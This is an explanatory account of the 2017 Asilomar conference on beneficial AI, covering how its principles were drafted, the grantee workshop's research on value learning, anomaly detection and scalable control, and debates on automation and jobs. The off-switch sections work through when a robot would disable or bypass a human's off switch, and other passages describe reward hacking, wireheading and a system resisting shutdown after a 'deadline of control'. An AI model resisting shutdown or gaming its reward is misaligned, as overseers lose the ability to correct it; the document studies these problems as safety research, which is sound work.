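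The main drawback of the privacy for outsiders was that they could not see how the principles came about. FLI's account of the procedure omits the groups' comments, the rejected versions and how much support each principle won beyond the required 90%. The privacy rule also prevents outsiders from checking whether a particular company's staff weakened a principle that would have bound their employer, though there is no evidence that this happened.

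The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited public comments after the conference, though the wording of the principles was already settled by then. This qualifies Blue and Hogan's complaint that the conference shut out the public. On FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, readers could choose among more than a dozen articles and join a moderated debate about each. FLI asked them to write only what they would also say in a classroom or seminar hall, and did not allow links to personal blogs.

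### What FLI recorded and released

FLI posted videos and slides from the conference only with the speaker's approval. On 12 January, four days after the conference ended, Conn wrote on the event page that it looked as though FLI would post "almost everything". The first five videos came out with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) on 2 February, and a page for the whole collection, *BAI Videos* (Conn, 2017), followed on 21 February.

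FLI's release of recordings and slides from the plenary sessions came close to what Conn had predicted. Videos are available for all eight panels, the conversation with Kahneman and at least 13 of the talks, including Sachs's *Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy*. Slides are available for at least eight talks. The event page has no separate link for Shane Legg's talk on Saturday or Heather Roff-Perkins's on Sunday. This does not prove that either speaker refused, since a technical fault could also explain the missing links, and both sat on panels that FLI did release. Blue and Hogan are therefore nearly right that all the talks are public.

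The panel videos are the more surprising part of the collection, since each needed the consent of several people. The policy and governance panel included the director of an intelligence research agency and a United Nations official, whom one might expect to be cautious. It is unclear from the videos whether little said on stage was sensitive or whether people who knew about the cameras kept sensitive remarks for later.

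FLI posted at most slides from the workshop talks and nothing from the workshop's eight panels. There are no recordings of the breakout sessions. The public can watch most of what happened in 15 of the main conference's 19 working hours, but not the four hours in which participants argued over the principles.

### Superintelligence in the middle of the programme

Alexander thought the conference was a "wildly successful" effort to make AI safety a normal subject, and that its programme helped. He joked that the organisers offered people free food and a few days of talk about autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, then put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Guests who worried about their reputations, he said, could tell their friends that they had come for the other subjects and had heard Musk talk about superintelligence only because they happened to be in the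 area.

The timetable partly supports this. Superintelligence was the fourth of the five plenary sessions, with economics the day before and law and ethics the morning after. But it came directly after the session on human-level AI, so the two most contested subjects filled all of Saturday's plenary time, and the banquet followed. Anyone who had read the programme would have known to expect the superintelligence session. FLI had also used much the same order in Puerto Rico, and the order makes sense without any strategy, since it runs from effects that are already visible to possible future ones and then to what governments might do.

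Alexander's point is more convincing for the mix of subjects than for their order. A computer scientist who thought superintelligence was science fiction still had good reasons to spend a weekend with leading economists and lawyers. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), Bengio named the economists on the first day, particularly Sachs, as his highlight. The title of the Saturday session, "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", also let sceptics attend without conceding anything. Alexander noted that many of the prestigious researchers who came were publicly sceptical.

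Few of those sceptics were on the main superintelligence panel, however. LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who had both publicly played down the danger, were on the morning's panel about human-level AI, and Andrew Ng, another sceptic, was on one of Friday's economics panels. Musk, Nick Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn, Stuart Russell and Sam Harris, who had all warned about advanced AI, held five of the nine seats on the superintelligence panel. Someone who watched only that panel would have overestimated how worried the guests were as a whole.

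Outsiders were more likely than the guests to get the impression that the conference was mainly about superintelligence. FLI put the superintelligence panel at the top of its first five videos, which also included Bostrom's talk and Bengio's on human-level AI. Only the other two, Brynjolfsson's talk on the economy and Matt Scherer's on managing public risk, dealt with something else. The panel was an obvious choice for attracting viewers because Musk was on it. The guests, however, had come to superintelligence after a day of mostly other subjects.

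### How far the agreement went

Alexander credited the meeting with creating common knowledge. A shared belief becomes common knowledge when each person also knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this in turn. The postdoc and his professor already agreed that the subject was worth studying, but both kept quiet because neither knew that the other agreed. To end the silence, they only had to find out what the other thought. When a hall full of eminent people applauds a call to break the taboo, everyone present can find this out at once.

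Alexander did not spell this out, but the format made agreement much easier to see than disagreement, even if nobody intended it. Everyone in a plenary session could see the applause, but an argument in a breakout session reached only one table. Alexander knew about the fights elsewhere only because friends had told him. The final survey then combined everyone's answers into a list of principles that had passed.

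Some of the disagreement came out in interviews that FLI published between January and July 2017. Of the 15 people interviewed, 12 are on the guest list. The sample was not neutral, because the interviewer worked for the organisers and asked people why they had signed the principles, and anyone who had refused to sign was unlikely to be included. This bias makes the doubts that interviewees did express more significant.

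Selman, who had helped plan the meeting, saw "much more agreement" than in Puerto Rico about the importance of AI safety and the responsibilities of researchers and companies. Toby Walsh was more guarded. In *Toby Walsh Interview* (Conn, 2017), he spoke of "some consensus around some of the interesting questions" but thought there were perhaps too many principles, several of which applied to any science. He also thought people at the conference were wrong to treat value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values, as a long-term issue. His examples of existing failures were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose output conflicted with the public's values about racism and sexism, and a program used in criminal sentencing that, he said, discriminated against black people.

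Dan Weld had stronger reservations, and said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing. He was troubled by the wording of many principles and by the lack of any indication of which ones mattered most. He said the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons was hard to apply, because each side could deny that it was racing and blame the other. He was also uneasy about the principle on catastrophic and existential risks, because it seemed to assume that AI had a significant chance of threatening humanity's existence. He signed because he thought the spirit of the list was right and it was important to move forward.

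This does not refute Alexander, whose claim was only about the value of the research. Weld said it was important for some people to think about the problems of human-level AI, and he applauded support for their work, but he objected that it might distract from dangers he expected much sooner. Selman held a similar but milder view. He thought a small chance of a very grave outcome deserved serious study, though not by everybody. The agreement Alexander saw was probably genuine on whether the research should exist, but it did not extend to how urgent the research was or how much attention it should get compared with unemployment and misuse.

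Weld also complained that he "never really found the right time" during the discussions to make one point. Others talked about AI that could surpass people at everything, but he expected AI to surpass them at one task after another long before then, as it already had at chess and at detecting credit card fraud. He thought such narrow systems could do great harm if people gave them enough power. His example was the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. That system was far less intelligent than DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which could not hurt anyone.

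Weld would also have liked more discussion of explainable machine learning, meaning methods that let people understand what a system has learned. A doctor needs to know why a program recommends a treatment, and Weld thought people would need similar explanations to check that a robot had correctly worked out what they wanted. Alexander recalled that the opacity of modern machine learning "kept coming up", and he illustrated it with a prisoner who is refused parole and can never find out why. Both accounts can be true. No plenary session had explainability as its declared subject, so it could come up repeatedly over three days without getting the sustained discussion Weld wanted.

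## The workshop for researchers with grants

Grant winners presented their projects to one another on 4 and 5 January. The grants were modest, averaging about $176,000 based on figures in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The speakers' slides show a field with many questions and few results. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey FLI prepared for the meeting, covers topics from decision theory to infinite ethics, while the experiments in the slides mostly used toy worlds, simple games and small datasets.

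### Inferring what people want

Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi, Owain Evans, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and Vincent Conitzer of Duke University spoke on Wednesday morning about value learning. They all addressed the problem that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a system that pursues only what they did write down may harm the rest.

Three of the five speakers wanted to build morality into AI more or less directly. According to Krakovna's summary of the workshop, Rossi would specify ethical laws as constraints on a system, Conitzer would look for patterns in people's ethical decisions, and Weller asked whether human moral concepts could become more precise and consistent. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes two approaches, extending game theory to include moral reasoning and training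 a program on human moral judgements. Game theory needs extending because it evaluates actions by their outcomes, while people also care about rights, such as privacy, and about the roles people occupy. But people's moral judgements "often suffer from serious flaws", according to the project summary in Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (2016), and a program trained on them would learn the flaws too.

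Evans had a $227,212 grant to study the same difficulty with ordinary preferences. Normally a programmer defines success and the system searches for behaviour that achieves it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes what a person does and estimates which goals would explain it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) treats this as a problem in probability. The program starts with many possible sets of preferences. For each set, it calculates how likely a person with those preferences would be to make the observed choices, then raises the probability of the sets that best explain them.

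That calculation requires a theory of how people's preferences lead to their choices. The usual theory is that people pick the best option, apart from random mistakes. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × expected value). If α is zero, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, the person comes closer to choosing perfectly.

Real mistakes are not random, however. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, the program does not treat the smoking as a mistake, because it happens so regularly. It infers that the person prefers smoking to being a non-smoker. The program may correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what they value.

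Evans and colleagues concentrated on one well-studied bias, hyperbolic discounting, in which people mark down future rewards steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose a reward d days away is worth its face value divided by 1 + d. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both offers are delayed by 30 days, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches back to preferring the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

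The researchers built this bias into simulated people walking around a small grid of restaurants. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and gives in when she gets close. Beth has the same preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café. From such walks, the program has to infer together the walker's preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting, amount of random error and whether she foresees her own weakness.

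In the most telling test, a walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once. A program without the bias inferred that the walker preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The program with the bias gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because the one successful visit was by Beth's detour, and someone who preferred donuts would have no reason to take a longer route to avoid them.

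The researchers then asked 50 people about the three walks, and 54% of the answers favoured the café. The margin of error was seven points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split. It does show that people didn't just count visits, since counting would have produced a large majority for donuts.

In another experiment, people who had no information about earlier walks often attributed the behaviour to ignorance. For example, Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Each of these explanations fits her walk but implies a different preference. More data helps, but the program can only choose among explanations that somebody has put into it. In his Asilomar slides, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans (2017) stressed that ignoring bias can lead to arbitrarily large errors even in everyday cases such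 as procrastination, and that a modified program can recover the true preferences. That recovery depends on having the right list of biases. The experiments also used human opinion as the standard of correctness, but people can misread each other, and Evans and colleagues called for an alternative standard.

Some researchers later tried to have the program learn the biases as well. Rohin Shah, who worked on this, told the podcast AXRP (2020) that the work originally aimed to find the right utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) for a superintelligent system to maximise. By then Shah no longer agreed with that reasoning. Researchers still study how to infer preferences from fallible people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person, possibly only partly rational, who signals a preference to a robot. The robot uses machine learning to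 estimate the person's utilities from the signal.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

Russell's talk concerned what a system should do while it is still unsure what people want. It started from an old worry, which Russell (2017) put as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it cannot complete the objective once it is off.

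Russell's answer was to give the robot no fixed objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game as partners. Their shared score depends on how well things go for the person, but only the person knows what that means. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions before acting and the person a reason to teach it. Russell argued that this would also remove the motive for wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal. The robot gains nothing by forging the signal if the signal is only evidence about what the person wants.

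*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works through the argument using a single decision by a robot. Russell was one of the paper's four authors, and FLI was one of its funders. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the person; switch itself off; or announce its plan and wait, which leaves the person free to press the off switch.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is.

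| Robot's choice | Result if the action is worth +10 | Result if it is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10, because the person lets it act | 0, because the person switches it off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is better by 4. The robot loses nothing when the action is good, because the person lets it go ahead, and it avoids the −10 when the action is bad. The person's decision gives the robot free information about the action's value. Free information received before a choice never leaves a sensible decision-maker worse off on average, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their result has the same structure. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action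 could be either good or bad.

Waiting is better even when the robot is confident. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the advantage of waiting shrinks from 4 to 0.1.

### How the argument fails

The example assumes a person who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the person presses the wrong button with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. Above that error rate, a robot that cares only about the person's good will bypass the person. If the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, an error rate above 1% is enough. In this simple case, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess.

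Sometimes the robot should bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation applies to an adult whom the robot wrongly takes for a toddler, because it relies on the robot's estimate of the person, whether or not that estimate is correct. If the robot is completely certain of an action's value, it will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes.

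The authors also considered people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. They split the robot's incentive to wait into a benefit and a drawback. The benefit increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's real value, while the drawback increases with the strength of the robot's initial opinion and with how often the person is likely to overrule it.

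Making the robot as uncertain as possible would address the problem but make the robot less useful. In simulations, it produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it easier to correct but reduced its value, and the loss grew as it had more actions to choose from. Designers under commercial pressure would therefore be tempted to make the robot too confident.

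The example also assumes that waiting does not lower the payoff and that the person is the only source of information. If a delay lowered the payoff by more than 4, the robot would do better to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that, with other sources available, a robot might disable its switch, find out the action's value for itself and then decide. In the example, it could get the full 6 this way without consulting anybody.

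Russell's list of open topics included two problems that the one-person game leaves out. One is a harder case, in which a robot is unaware that people care about something at all. For example, a robot that has never considered privacy will not be uncertain about it, and so will see no reason to ask. The other is how to serve many people who want different things.

Theorists kept working on human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which appeared that August, reformulated the problem to cover people whom the robot cannot always trust to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves that when a person is only partly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. The paper therefore advises against building AI on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. It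 assumes that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, which it describes as unlikely in practice.

### The lightning talks

Thomas Dietterich, Manuela Veloso, Bart Selman and Jürgen Schmidhuber closed the first morning with a panel on whether people would ever build human-level AI. After lunch, seven speakers gave an hour of lightning talks: Dario Amodei and Catherine Olsson of OpenAI, Andrew Critch, Eric Drexler, Allan Dafoe, Schmidhuber and Toby Walsh.

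Amodei (2017), in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, used the time to argue for experiments on existing systems. Universe was OpenAI's new platform for training AI agents on games and other software. Amodei named five problems to study there:

- negative side effects, or damage to things that the stated goal leaves out;
- reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended job;
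- scalable supervision, needed because people can check only a small part of what a system does;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without a disastrous error;
- distributional shift, or meeting conditions unlike those in training.

The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again is an example of reward hacking, and Amodei could show a video of a real case, under the heading "Reward Hacking in the Wild". Russell began with an ideal robot and asked what it would have reason to do, whereas Amodei began with software that was already misbehaving and asked what people could learn from it. In 2017 hardly anyone could say how to combine the two approaches, since the off-switch game has a single move and the agents in Universe had no representation of a person who might want something.

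### Proofs or trials for systems that change themselves

The Wednesday afternoon session covered verification, safe self-modification and complexity. The speakers were Selman, Stefano Ermon of Stanford, Katja Grace, Critch, Ramana Kumar and Bas Steunebrink. Kumar and Steunebrink both discussed how a system can rewrite itself and remain safe, but disagreed about the role of proof.

Consider a system that will change itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to accept that whatever the new version proves is true. But a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It could hand over to a successor with weaker powers of proof, though after enough generations the successors could prove little. Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective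 Reasoning*, the summary of Kumar's $36,750 grant, compares such problems to sophisticated versions of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

One proposed way out is model polymorphism, in which a system proves an action safe for some unspecified number of further steps rather than for all time. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) had shown how to support this in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, though they had to assume that extremely large infinite sets exist. Kumar's project then tried the idea in Botworld, a toy world simple enough to check every detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, the main aim was to find out how far the theory was from a working program. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) told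 the workshop that proofs about AI in general were "premature" because nobody yet had a clear specification of what to prove. They thought a system's reasoning about itself was the one area where formal methods could already help.

Steunebrink, who worked at the company NNAISENSE and at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, thought that proof in advance was the wrong aim. "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity", Steunebrink told the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and a proof about a simplified world may not hold in the real one. FLI had granted $196,650 for the alternative, experience-based AI. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) gives five conditions for a change that a system makes to itself: it should be small, add to what is there, remain provisional, be rated over time and be reversible. The system starts from a small "seed", grows its knowledge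 in separate pieces and simulates an action before committing to it. It keeps changes that work well in practice and removes those that work badly, so the evidence of improvement comes after the change. Steunebrink could point to one existing program built this way.

This is closer to how engineers improve software, and it does not need a complete description of the world. But it is safe only if somebody, or the system itself, notices a bad change while there is still time to reverse it. A hundred small changes can each earn a good rating and still add up to something unwanted, and some harm cannot be reversed. Steunebrink answered part of this objection by arguing that people have to teach the system firm ethical constraints before it can stop someone, by force or by persuasion, from pressing the off switch. After that, in Steunebrink's view, only the system can control itself. Steunebrink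 called this point the "deadline of control" but gave no test for how near it was.

In the talk, Steunebrink also criticised some of FLI's draft principles, two days before the main conference considered them. One draft required any system that modifies algorithms to preserve the "verifiable safety of the full new system". Steunebrink called this approach "wrong and unsafe". A newer draft called instead for strict safety and control measures, but Steunebrink thought it still missed the point because it did not mention teaching a system how its actions could lead to ethical violations. Steunebrink also complained that the draft on responsibility named designers and builders but left out the people who would teach a system afterwards.

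The six speakers and Walsh then formed a panel on "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". Takeoff is the period in which self-improving AI increasingly surpasses human ability. A fast takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes. Conn listed the panellists but did not report their answers.

Self-improving AI has since become a subject for policy as well as logic. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced a project with FLI on its governance and control. The initial grant of $875,000 is nearly four times what Kumar and Steunebrink received together.

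### Recognising the unfamiliar

Russell's robot needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. On Thursday morning, Dietterich, Veloso, Percy Liang, Long Ouyang, Paul Christiano, Fuxin Li and Brian Ziebart gave talks on control and on identifying and managing uncertainty.

Dietterich, of Oregon State University, worked on what the Future of Life Institute called the "open category problem". An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object assigns any new kind to one of those thousand categories, often with no sign that anything is wrong.

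In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) first tested conformal prediction, a standard method in which the program gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The set is chosen to include the right label with, for example, 95% probability. The program measures how odd each label would look for the new object and drops those that look too odd. If the object is of an unknown kind, every label should look too odd and the set should be empty.

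The team trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, then showed it mushrooms. They scored each answer's ambiguity by dividing the number of labels in the set minus one by the number of known categories minus one. With four categories, a single label scores 0, all four labels score 1 and the empty set scores −1/3. They ran similar tests on other data, leaving some categories out of the training. The scores on handwritten digits were below zero, which was the right direction, but "far from perfect". Fern and colleagues concluded that the standard method could not reliably detect unknown kinds of object.

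This failure was useful because it showed that the 95% guarantee holds only if the right label is among those the program knows, so it doesn't apply in the situation that worried Dietterich. The team therefore put an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual something is, in front of the classifier to check whether each object belongs to a known kind. If it does, the classifier labels it, and if not, the system raises an alarm.

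To choose an anomaly detector, Fern and colleagues compared eight on 25,685 test sets. The sets varied in how well the anomalies were hidden among normal cases, how rare they were, how tightly they clustered and how much irrelevant information surrounded them. A method called Isolation Forest came out slightly ahead of the other leading methods. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and unusual cases tend to end up alone after few splits. Two established methods did surprisingly badly. Fern and colleagues ended by asking what a system should do after an alarm. Stopping is sensible for an image classifier but a poor response for a car on a motorway. They also asked how to prove that the system and its alarm were safe together.

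*Thomas G. Dietterich*, Dietterich's personal page at Oregon State, describes a later move to anomaly detection in deep learning. The workshop's comparison had used hand-selected features, whereas a deep network learns its own, and Dietterich expected detection to work differently in deep networks.

Liang, of Stanford, questioned how researchers measure success. A program that is wrong in 1% of cases looks excellent on average. But an adversary will search for those errors, and so may a system that maximises a score, if they make some option look better than it is. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017), in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, proposed two other standards. Under the first, the program must either answer correctly or reply "don't know". To achieve this with little computation, they picked two models at random from all those that fitted the training data, and the program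 answered only when the two agreed. They tested it on geography questions, such as the population of Texas.

The second standard was to estimate a program's error rate on new data without knowing the right answers. The method uses three independent views of each example. If the predictions from all three agree, the answer is probably right. Both methods depend heavily on their assumptions. The first assumes that one of the candidate models is perfect, and the second assumes that the views are independent once the true answer is fixed. If all three views are misleading in the same way, the predictions will agree and be wrong. Liang closed by asking whether anyone could weaken the assumptions.

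In Krakovna's summary, Li and Ziebart were even more cautious. Li would test whether each case was normal and refuse to go beyond familiar data. Ziebart would assume the worst case that still matched past observations.

In slides from the day before, Evans pointed out that a system that learns by trial and error may need to try a catastrophic action to learn that it is bad. Evans proposed that a person watch the system, block such actions before they happen and attach a large penalty to them. A classifier learns from these interventions and eventually replaces the person. The classifier must then recognise dangerous actions unlike any it has seen, which is a practical version of Dietterich's problem. Evans listed reliable generalisation among the unsolved parts.

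Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, argued that if a safe system costs much more or performs much worse than an unsafe one, somebody will skimp on safety and unsafe AI will gain influence. Christiano therefore wanted a safe counterpart to whatever kind of AI worked, nearly as efficient as the original and able to keep up as the technology improved. For reinforcement learning (training by reward), Christiano proposed building up the reward in stages. An expert trains a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together, taking more time, to reach better decisions than either could alone. Those decisions train a stronger agent, and the cycle repeats.

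For the scheme to work, each team of a person and an agent must be more capable than the last agent and still safe. Christiano listed this among the "many problems to solve". A small fault in an early round might grow in later ones. Christiano also wanted to reduce human feedback, because people cannot judge everything a system does.

A simpler part of the plan soon worked. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017) described an algorithm, developed with DeepMind's safety team, that infers what people want from their choices of the better of two behaviours. Companies now use later versions of this method to train chatbots. People using it don't have to write down a goal, but they still have to recognise the better behaviour.

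### The red-team panel

Before lunch on Thursday, Amodei, Drexler, Jan Leike, Liang and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute formed a red team panel on what could go wrong with AGI and how people could avoid it. A red team is a group that attacks a plan to find its weaknesses.

The panel brought together people from OpenAI, DeepMind, universities and a non-profit that had long warned about superintelligence, so it could have tested the morning's proposals rigorously. There is no public recording of this or the other workshop panels, but two panellists had described their concerns in their own talks. Amodei's five problems all involved harm that AI systems cause by accident, and Liang had just warned about rare errors that a powerful optimiser might find. It is unknown whether either repeated these concerns on the panel, or whether Yudkowsky accepted them. Amodei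 later joined Saturday's panel on the technical research agenda.

### Governance, education and forecasting

The last session, on Thursday afternoon, began with talks on governance and ethics by Nick Bostrom, Wendell Wallach of Yale, Heather Roff, Peter Asaro of the New School and Moshe Vardi of Rice University. Bostrom looked for goals that policy should meet during a transition to machine intelligence, and Krakovna listed efficiency, coordination and the common good. Vardi planned to organise a multidisciplinary summit on automation and jobs.

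Roff's project concerned "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Many people agree that humans should keep such control, but they can mean very different things by it. Roff wanted to define it at the three levels that armies use: tactical (a single engagement), operational (a campaign) and strategic (the aims of a war). A weapon could meet the definition at one level and fail it at another. If an officer approves every target but machines start exchanges faster than governments can respond, humans have tactical control but not strategic control. Conversely, a government may choose its war aims carefully but let software decide each shot. If a treaty demanded human control without specifying the level, states could choose whichever level was easiest to meet.

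Asaro asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon causes wrongful harm, and wanted clear definitions of autonomy, agency and liability first. The two projects are connected because if nobody had enough control to prevent an unlawful killing, it is hard to hold anybody responsible for it. Both problems can arise without superintelligence, and both would remain even if Russell's robot worked perfectly, because a weapon that defers to its operator can still kill the wrong people.

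Next, Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, and Christiano gave talks on education, then discussed with Critch how to train and mentor safety researchers. Evans's team had begun an online textbook for this purpose in 2016. It includes working code, explains how to infer preferences from behaviour, and assumes knowledge only of mathematics and programming. According to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), the team hoped to attract people from outside AI. They had anecdotal evidence that such material worked, since some people with mathematical talent had come to the field through blog posts. Even a handful of recruits mattered, because a few dozen grants made up much of the field at the time.

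The workshop ended with forecasting. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project gave the last grant-funded talk, then joined Dafoe and Anthony Aguirre on a panel on prediction moderated by Jaan Tallinn. Grace, who had spoken the day before, ran AI Impacts, another funded project on forecasting. The Future of Life Institute noted in its description of the project that many experts thought AI would, within a century, be able to do almost anything a person could, yet there had been very little research on when that would happen or how to make it go well.

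## The sessions on economics, law, policy and ethics

Friday morning's opening session began with economics and ended with law. Erik Brynjolfsson spoke first and the law professor Ryan Calo spoke last.

Calo had argued before the conference that American officials knew too little about robots to make good decisions about them. In a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, he proposed a federal robotics commission to advise courts, states and other agencies. It would not make rules at first. It would help officials who lack expertise, but it would do less for those who cannot find out what a company is building, a problem Matt Scherer raised on Sunday.

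### Will workers go the way of horses?

Brynjolfsson (2017), in *AI and the Economy*, quoted the economist Wassily Leontief's prediction that human workers would be replaced as horses were, and listed five reasons why it might be wrong. The world has more jobs than ever, despite centuries of warnings that work would disappear. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them, and making more takes labour. Human wants have no limit. Some jobs need human skills; for example, the United States had more bank tellers and secretaries in 2009 than in 1999. Finally, unlike horses, people can change the rules, by revolt if necessary.

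The argument about cheaper goods depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a machine halves the labour that each item requires. If the lower price triples sales, employment rises by half. If sales grow by only 50%, employment falls by a quarter. Economists call the assumption that the amount of work is fixed the lump of labour fallacy, but rejecting that assumption is not enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

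Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that an economist at the conference had used the example of horses to explain to him why history is a weaker guide than it seems. The stirrup made horses more useful and the railway took over their long journeys, and the number of horses rose after both inventions. It fell after the car arrived. Someone who judged by the earlier inventions would have wrongly predicted the car's effect, and AI could resemble either the car or the earlier inventions.

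David Siegel, a co-founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma, disputed the claim about unlimited wants. He was not at Asilomar, but he discussed the same questions with McAfee at MIT that March. Their conversation is transcribed in *EAC Panel on AI and Jobs* (2017), from the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines (CBMM), one of the Asilomar sponsors. Siegel imagined an economy of dogs, who want food and a flea collar. Offering them iPhones would not make that economy grow. He thought people had limits too, since any new activity takes time from an old one. McAfee replied that plenty of work still needed doing, such as keeping company with old people who go days without speaking to anyone, but he doubted that markets would pay for all of it. Unlimited wants create jobs only if the people who have them also have money, or somebody else pays.

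Brynjolfsson's main concern was therefore distribution. Digital technology makes the economy larger, he said, but no economic law guarantees that most people will gain. He distinguished three ways in which it can favour some people over others:

- skill-biased change raises the pay of educated workers relative to everyone else;
- capital-biased change moves income from workers to the owners of machines and software;
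- superstar-biased change lets a few people or firms serve a whole market, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

More education is a sensible policy if the problem is a shortage of skills, but it will not help much if the gains are going to shareholders.

Brynjolfsson also said that since the Puerto Rico meeting, economists who worried about automation had gone from "lonely voices" to a "growing chorus". He cited the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, who thought robots were a far greater threat than globalisation, and an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each additional industrial robot in the United States eliminated about seven jobs. That estimate came from comparing local labour markets with more and fewer robots, so it may miss jobs that cheaper goods create elsewhere.

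Alexander had the impression that most of the economists at Asilomar thought technological unemployment was real and already happening. A friend warned him that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample. (Brynjolfsson noted in his slides that the American Economic Association was holding its own session on AI at the same time.) To check, Alexander looked up a survey of leading economists and was surprised to find that they were uncertain but leaned toward the same view.

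Brynjolfsson called his attitude "mindful optimism", in contrast to unconditional optimism. *Erik Brynjolfsson* (2017), a summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports his view that the challenge was rapidly changing work, not a world without work. His last slide listed 17 kinds of policy that a mindful optimist might use, from wealth taxes to occupational licensing, and ended with "etc." It did not rank them. The speakers that afternoon had narrower lists, which differed from one another.

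### Automating work and augmenting it

Daniela Rus, a roboticist who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, opened Friday afternoon's session on economics. She then joined Andrew Ng, Mustafa Suleyman, Peter Norvig and Moshe Vardi on a panel about how AI was "automating and augmenting work", that is, replacing people at tasks or helping them do those tasks better or faster.

Vardi had covered the subject in his workshop talk the day before. *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* (Vardi, 2017) compared American manufacturing output with manufacturing jobs and showed how many men were in the labour force. McAfee used the same kinds of figures to show that a country could produce more while a large group of its people worked less.

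McAfee remarked at MIT that every chief executive he had talked to described their company's products as augmentation, and Siegel answered that they were not telling the truth. Siegel said that a tool that makes an average worker much better is hard to design, so a company will first try to replace the worker. He said that about 90% of the start-up proposals he saw aimed to automate some human activity. This is one investor's impression, and the proposals may reflect what entrepreneurs think investors want to hear.

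Augmenting workers and replacing them are less different than they sound. If software lets one accountant do the work of two, it has augmented that accountant, but whether the second keeps a job depends on how much more accounting people buy at the lower price.

### McAfee on the middle of the labour market

McAfee, Brynjolfsson's colleague at MIT and his co-author on two books, organised his talk as answers to frequently asked questions. According to MIT IDE's *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017), he described a gradual "hollowing out" of mid-level jobs over 40 years and blamed it on the automation of routine work. He went through the evidence again at MIT in March and called that presentation an echo of an earlier conference talk, very probably the one at Asilomar.

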